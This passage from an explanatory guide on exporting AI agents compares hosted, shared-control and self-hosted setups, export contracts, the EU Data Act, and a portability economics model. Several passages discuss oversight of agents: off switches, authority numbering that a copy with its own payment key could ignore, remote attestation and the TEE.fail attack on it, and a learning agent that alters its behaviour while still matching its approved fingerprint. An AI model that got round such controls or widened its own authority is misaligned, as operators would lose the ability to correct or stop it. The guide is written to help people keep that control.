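| Contents | The exact version, missing parts and known faults | Version 14, without parcel tracking |
| Permitted changes | Which changes the operator may make alone | The shop may edit its opening hours, but a new model needs written consent and a safety test |
| Certificate | Who contacts the issuer, who pays for a reassessment and when the badge comes off | The shop shows no badge until the auditor confirms in writing that the certificate covers its copy |
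| Monitoring | Who reviews the copy's work and what data the operator sends | Each shop sends the retailer one randomly chosen decision a day |
| Incidents | Who warns whom, and how quickly | The shop reports any injury or fire within 24 hours |
| Updates | How long support lasts, who receives warnings and how soon the operator must act | The shop installs safety updates within two days |
| Stopping | Who may stop the copy, and how | Either party may cancel its payment credentials |
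| Costs | How the parties share compensation, and what insurance they need | The shop pays for harm caused by its own changes, and both parties carry insurance |
| Ending | What happens if the maker, platform or model disappears | An independent firm holds the code, tests and documents |

The monitoring clause lets the retailer combine results from all 40 shops. Each shop would have only seven reviewed decisions a week, too few to reveal a modest rise in errors, but together they would have 280.

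The insurance requirement exists because a promise to share the cost is worthless if the other party can't pay. Schmitt sued the certifier after the company that made her implants became insolvent.

An operator leaving a large platform will often have to accept the platform's standard terms, though the EU Data Act gives customers some rights when they switch cloud services. The operator can still use the table to find what the terms leave out, and then insure against the risk or decide not to export. If the same company makes and runs the copy, it can turn the agreement into an internal document that assigns each job to a named person.

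The parties should also keep these records:

- the signed inventory and the fingerprints of the exported files
- the copy's test results, case by case
- every change to the copy, who made it and who agreed to it
- every warning and update, with the dates of sending, receipt and installation
- incident reports and letters to and from the certifier

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for these records. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and no more than ten years from the product's release (25 for some injuries that take a long time to appear). Privacy law may prevent the retailer from keeping every customer conversation for ten years, but most of these records contain little personal data. If a company fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence,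 the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

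## Choosing between hosting, shared control and full export

An operator that leaves its agent on the hosted platform avoids most of the disputes an export agreement has to settle, but gives up whatever it hoped to gain by exporting. Several companies now offer a middle option, in which the agent runs partly or wholly on the operator's systems and another party keeps some control.

### The case for export

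Some companies need to control where their data goes. On 2 December 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Anthropic announced that customers could have Claude models running inside their own data centres. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) explains why three companies were interested. Akbank, a Turkish bank, faces strict local rules on where its systems and data are located. Forlex, which makes legal software in Brazil, said that professional secrecy leads many law firms to keep client information in their own data centres. The energy company Petrobras was still studying whether the arrangement was practical, worth the money and compatible with its requirements for digital sovereignty. These examples come from a product launch, so they are a poor guide to how common such needs are, but better hosting abroad wouldn't help a bank that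 must keep its data in Turkey.

Prices and competition are a second reason to allow export. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, argues that once developers have built on a platform, its owner can raise fees, send them less work or favour its own agents. A developer who can leave has some protection against this. Export also matters because a platform can close, as Agent Builder did.

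*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) argues that an agent may outlast its model, its harness and the computer it runs on, and that its user will want its memory and unfinished work to survive each replacement. The paper argues that portability can give users more control and make them less dependent on one provider, but warns that it can also move an agent somewhere less secure.

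None of these reasons necessarily requires full self-hosting. The bank needs its data in a particular place, and a customer worried about closure may only need a copy it knows it can run elsewhere.

### The case for keeping agents hosted

A hosted platform provides one place to watch, correct and stop an agent. The companies that sell hosting make this case most actively. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* recommends the hosted version of its coding agent for most enterprises and tells the rest to assign engineers to set up and maintain their own. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) promises harness updates alongside new models, as Anthropic does for its own hosted service. One customer reported that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 on OpenAI's service, but OpenAI chose the testimonial and the customer designed the evaluation.

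Although both companies earn money from hosting, the argument for central control doesn't depend on their claims. In the earlier example, 40 franchise shops ran separate copies, and slow updates raised the number of wrong decisions from about 60 to about 1,050. But central control also means that a bad update or a closure affects every customer at once.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract for classified US military work under which the models run only in the cloud. OpenAI runs the safety software, can update its classifiers (automatic filters for prohibited uses), and keeps staff with security clearance involved. The company refused to put its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, because the military might use them for autonomous lethal weapons. It argues that cloud deployment lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its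 three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

The argument that cloud hosting helps OpenAI detect misuse is strong, since OpenAI can't update a filter on a device it can't reach. The argument that hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons is weaker. OpenAI writes that such weapons would require edge deployment, but a weapon with a network connection could in principle act on a cloud model's output, so preventing this use still depends partly on the filters and the contract.

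Anthropic told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, the company has no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It had a legal reason to stress this, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, contending that it was interfering in how the military could use its technology.

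OpenAI presented its continuing control as a safeguard, while Anthropic cited its lack of control to reassure a customer that feared interference. A retailer would probably welcome a provider that can stop a faulty refund agent, but an army might not want its provider to be able to stop an agent in the middle of an operation.

### Why a platform might profit from letting agents leave

Xie uses a model to explain why a platform that profits from keeping agents might still help them leave. The model covers outside developers who build agents on the platform and earn money from them there.

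Suppose a developer could spend $10,000 on connections and tests that would earn $15,000 on the platform but only $4,000 anywhere else. Once the developer has spent the money, the platform can raise its fees until the developer keeps little more than $4,000. A developer who expects this won't spend the $10,000, a problem economists call hold-up. If the developer could take its test records and settings to a rival and earn $12,000 there, the investment would be worth making, and the platform could still collect up to $3,000 that it would otherwise not earn.

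The model has five stages:

1. The origin platform decides how much developers may take with them and how reliable the evidence about it will be.
2. A destination platform decides how much of an imported record it will recognise.
3. Developers decide how much to invest.
4. The origin platform sets its fees.
5. Developers stay, leave or, where the rules allow, use both platforms.

Portability, *p*, runs from 0 (no special right to take anything) to 1 (the right to take everything the rules allow). A developer can count on keeping a return of *r(p)* on each unit of investment, and *r* rises with *p*. Investing *e* costs *ce²/2*, so each unit costs more than the last. The developer invests until the cost of the next unit, *ce*, equals the return it can keep, which gives *e = r(p)/c*. Investment therefore rises with portability.

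Developers still invest too little because they ignore how their work benefits other agents. If a task needs three agents that each succeed 90% of the time, it succeeds about 73% of the time. Improving one of them to 99% raises this to 80%, which makes the other two more valuable even if the platform attracts no new customers. The platform gains from such improvements, so it has a reason to encourage them.

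Portability raises the platform's profit if the value of the extra investment exceeds these costs:

- the larger earnings the platform must leave to every developer, even on work they would have done anyway
- exporting and converting the records
- business lost to rivals
- harm from records that are false, out of date or unauthorised

The platform also pays for verification. Xie illustrates the model with six developers and invented units. With verification reliability of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give these results:

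| Portability | Investment by each developer | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.8 |
| 0.42 | 0.41 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 5.6 |

The platform does best at a portability level of 0.42. Full portability leaves it worse off than no portability, because it has to leave so much of the return with developers. If the agents did not benefit one another, the platform's best choice would be zero portability.

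Xie proposes that each record name the task, the agent's version, the test procedure, the issuer, the permissions and the date, since a single score could hide a change in any of them. Better verification reduces harm, but it also makes a developer's record more valuable to rivals, so the origin platform may export less of it. Portability can also stall when the origin platform won't pay to build an export until somebody will accept it, and the destination platform won't pay to accept records until somebody exports them.

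The result assumes that the origin can't make a binding promise about all its future fees, that the destination can commit to a rule for recognising records, and that developers respond to the return they can protect. In the basic version, the platform takes everything above what a developer could earn elsewhere, but Xie shows that portability still raises investment when developers and the platform each have some bargaining power. The division into no, partial and full portability also assumes that further investment brings diminishing returns. The model leaves out price competition between similar platforms, customers' choices and platforms that favour their own agents.

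Xie has no data on real developers, and the table's numbers don't describe any actual platform. The model is also about moving to another platform that recognises the record, and an operator that hosts its own agent may have no such platform to move to. The model includes the harm from bad records and allows for wider security costs, but it omits the daily monitoring that stops when an agent leaves. It is therefore a stronger argument for making exit possible than for leaving.

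It also does not support requiring platforms to export everything. A platform will offer too little portability if what it loses by offering it is mainly gained by others, but it may offer too much if moving agents creates duplicated systems or security risks that burden others. Xie recommends that regulators focus on permission, verification and acceptance by the destination.

### Moving an agent without leaving two in charge

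Zhao and Zhao deal with the practical side of leaving. They define the lasting part of an agent as its identity record, its memory (including unfinished tasks) and its "body", which is the code, instructions, tools and policies. The model, harness, computer and chat channel are replaceable. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Stop the old agent from accepting work and mark its authority as out of date.
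2. Save its identity, memory, code version and unfinished tasks. Secrets can stay behind.
3. Before changing anything on the new host, check the saved files and whether the host has what the agent needs.
4. Connect the new host's model, tools and credentials.
5. Load the saved material and start fresh sessions.
6. Run checks, give the new copy authority and resume the same tasks.

If the new host lacks a capability, the loss should be visible and the agent should "fail closed", meaning it refuses the affected work and doesn't silently use a substitute. Suppose the refund agent's new host can't reach the list of exceptions to the returns policy. The agent couldn't tell which requests involve an exception, so it would have to send every refund decision to staff. This would disrupt the retailer's work, but somebody would notice within minutes, whereas the silent loss in the earlier example caused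 60 extra wrong decisions a day. New capabilities also need approval. If the new server happens to have access to personnel files, the agent should not get that access just because it moved.

Copying an agent's memory does not give the copy the right to continue as that agent. Zhao and Zhao give each period of authority a number. If the original holds number 8 and its successor holds 9, systems that follow the scheme reject instructions numbered 8, even if the original reconnects later. The original can take over again only after a person has confirmed that the new copy isn't running. An operator that wants to run two copies at once, such as a retailer splitting requests between the original and the export, has to declare the second a replica or a separate agent and decide what each may do.

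The scheme depends on cooperation, because a copy with its own working payment key can ignore the numbers, and an outside service won't check them unless someone builds that check. The retailer should therefore also cancel the original's credentials when the successor takes over.

In the main test, Zhao and Zhao moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and changed its chat channel from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory and 22 past task records survived. A separate series used simple arithmetic tasks, with a person supervising throughout. Five round trips between two systems succeeded at the first attempt, and an agent recovered after the researchers killed its process. The researchers tested the fail-closed rule only in software, never in a live move. The results are encouraging evidence that files and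 tasks can survive a move, but they don't show that the agent makes the same decisions afterwards.

### Arrangements that share control

In the lightest arrangement, the provider runs the agent and the customer runs its tools. The reason given in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* is that sensitive files stay on systems the customer controls, where its network rules and audit logs already apply. According to Anthropic's guide to self-hosted sandboxes, the customer's software collects each job from a queue, runs the tools and sends the results back. Anthropic therefore still receives the results, and it keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it.

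Anthropic's *Security model* states that, in this arrangement, the company can't inspect the customer's sandbox, separate one tool from another inside it, enforce deletion of data there or know for certain that someone has stolen the customer's access key. A stolen key stops working at the next request after the customer cancels it. In OpenAI's version, the key inside the sandbox can only connect a computer to the service, which limits what a thief could do with it.

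Since 12 November 2026, some customers have been able to run nearly all of Anthropic's agent service on their own systems, through a private beta announced in Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) explains that the customer runs the server, the database of past sessions and the machines where tools run, while Claude runs outside the customer's systems. The customer can call the model through Anthropic or a cloud company, and KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) reports that it can also choose another model provider. This is similar to a code export, except that Anthropic supplies a ready-made harness and a log of every step. The customer has to install the security fixes.

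AWS's new offer reverses these roles, with the customer providing space and electricity while AWS installs and runs the machines, including the model, in the customer's data centre. AWS says its design prevents everyone else, including its own staff and Anthropic, from reading the customer's data. AWS also runs a version of Anthropic's agent service in its cloud. According to Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*, the agent's tools in that version stay in the customer's account, while AWS stores the agent's memory and history.

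Control can also include the right to search for misuse. Under the Anthropic safeguards scheme described earlier, the customer holds the encryption keys to its stored conversations and Anthropic's software scans those conversations every 15 minutes, according to 24.kg's *Собственное облако клиента. Новую систему защиты данных представила Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The refund agent would handle about 21 requests between scans. If a scan finds a possible attack, Anthropic receives a signal but not the conversation.

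### What remote attestation can prove

When two parties share control, one may want proof of what the other is running. With remote attestation, a computer gives another party hardware-backed evidence of the software it has loaded. Suppose a payment company wants to issue payment credentials only to franchise shops that run the approved version of the refund agent:

1. As the shop's server starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and a security chip records the fingerprints.
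2. The payment company sends the server a random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the number with a key that should never leave it.
4. The payment company checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and the fingerprints against its approved list. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording.
5. If everything matches, the payment company issues a credential that expires soon.

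Attestation ties files to a particular machine at a particular time, while an ordinary fingerprint shows only which files somebody has. If the operator hosts the model itself, attestation can include the weights.

Attestation doesn't show that the approved software makes good decisions. Like an ordinary fingerprint, it may leave out the agent's documents, memory and permissions, and it can miss an attack that happens after the software has loaded. Evidence from the shop's server doesn't show anything about a model that runs at the provider. In their tests, for example, Zhao and Zhao could record the model names their software reported but had no independent evidence of which models the providers had run.

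The check may also be meant to guard against the operator. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the secret keys used for attestation on recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that costs under $1,000. Attestation is therefore better evidence about a machine in a guarded data centre than about one in a shop whose owner wants to cheat.

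A further difficulty is that attestation describes the software somebody approved, but an agent that keeps learning soon becomes different from it, as *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose the refund agent writes itself a note that customers who mention a lawyer should always get their money back. Its code would still match the approved fingerprint, even though the note could change how it handles refunds.

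Qin and colleagues, writing about robots, propose setting the agent's authority separately from its knowledge. The agent could learn freely within its limits, but any wider authority would need the operator's signature, and a separate program would check the effect of each action. The refund agent could still write the note about lawyers, but it couldn't raise its own $200 limit. The researchers have built such systems and acknowledge that the protection depends on the checking program judging effects correctly.

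### What the EU Data Act requires

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854) has given customers the right to move from a cloud service to another provider or to their own premises. The Act doesn't mention AI agents, but its broad definition of a cloud service very likely covers a hosted agent platform.

The contract can't require more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. After that, the customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching.

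The customer can take its "exportable data", meaning the inputs, outputs and related metadata generated by its use of the service. It can also take digital assets that it has a right to use independently of the contract. The Act's recitals include configuration settings and access rights among these assets. For the refund agent, the right to export very likely covers the retailer's instructions, settings, uploaded documents and test cases. It probably also covers traces and memory, though courts have yet to decide. It doesn't cover the provider's trade secrets, which could include its harness, scoring software and abuse detection.

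The Act does not guarantee that the agent will work after the move. Its strongest rule, on helping customers reach comparable results with a new provider, applies only to basic infrastructure such as servers and storage. Agent platforms mostly have to offer open interfaces and export data in a common machine-readable format. Trial versions are exempt, which might have mattered to customers of Agent Builder, a beta product. Services built largely to one customer's specification are exempt from some of the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules, so an operator should check the current text.

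The contract must list every category of data and digital assets that the customer can take. Before signing, the retailer can compare that list with its inventory and ask about anything missing.

### Choosing for the refund agent

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Who can correct or stop the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The provider supplies monitoring tools, updates and an off switch | The administrators and the provider | Dependence on the provider's prices and plans |
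| Hosted agent, tools on the operator's systems | Files and tools stay in-house | The administrators and the provider; the operator can also shut off the tools | The provider still sees what the tools return |
| Operator runs the agent, provider runs the model | The operator holds the records and credentials | The operator; the provider only by cutting off the model | The operator has to do the monitoring and install fixes |
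| AWS runs the model in the operator's data centre | Data stays on site without the operator running the hardware | The operator, for an agent it runs; AWS, for the model | Dependence on AWS, plus space and power |
| Full self-hosting | Works offline, and nobody can withdraw the model | The operator alone | The operator has to do everything |

If the retailer still has a choice, it should keep the refund agent hosted. The agent needs a connection anyway to reach the order and payment systems, and no law in this example requires its data to stay on the retailer's premises. Its most likely faults are ordinary wrong decisions, which the retailer can correct fastest in one place. The 40 franchise shops should share the hosted agent so that one correction reaches all of them.

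Export is unlikely to save money. Suppose hosting costs $1,000 a month on top of the model, and running the agent in-house would take a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $120,000 a year. That time would cost $2,500 a month, so the hosting charge would have to rise to two and a half times its current level before export broke even. OpenAI's Agents API has no separate hosting charge, although Xie expects platforms to change this kind of price once customers depend on them.

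The retailer should still prepare to leave. It can keep the payment key and the $200 hold in its own payment software, save its instructions and test cases outside the platform, and run an exported copy against a test account once a year. If the platform announces that it is closing, the retailer will already know what it has to rebuild.

A legal rule on data would change the choice. If only the files had to stay in-house and the provider could lawfully see what the tools returned, running the tools on the retailer's systems would be enough. If the session records also had to stay in-house, the retailer would need to run the agent itself and pay for the monitoring. If even the model calls had to stay on site, it would need AWS's arrangement or full self-hosting.

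### Choosing for an agent that works offline

Suppose a shipping company wants an agent to help engineers diagnose pump faults on a vessel that has no connection for 21 days at a time. The company can't use a hosted model or any arrangement that needs a provider's approval during the voyage, so it has to choose full self-hosting with a downloadable model.

The company also has to accept that nobody ashore can correct the agent until the ship returns. If engineers ask 40 questions a day and 2% of the answers are wrong, the agent will give about 17 wrong answers in 21 days before anyone ashore can review its records. The agent should therefore only advise, with no access to the controls, and an engineer should check each suggestion against the manual before touching a pump. If nobody aboard is qualified to do that, the company shouldn't send the agent.

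Before departure, the company should test the exact model and documents on the ship's own computer, with the network disconnected. If the agent can't open a pump's manual, it should refuse to answer questions about that pump. A named officer needs an off switch that works without a connection. The agent's access to the ship's records can depend on a 30-day credential, which allows for a nine-day delay but stops a forgotten copy from using them indefinitely. In port, the company can collect the traces, review the wrong answers, install signed updates and decide whether to renew the credential for the next voyage.
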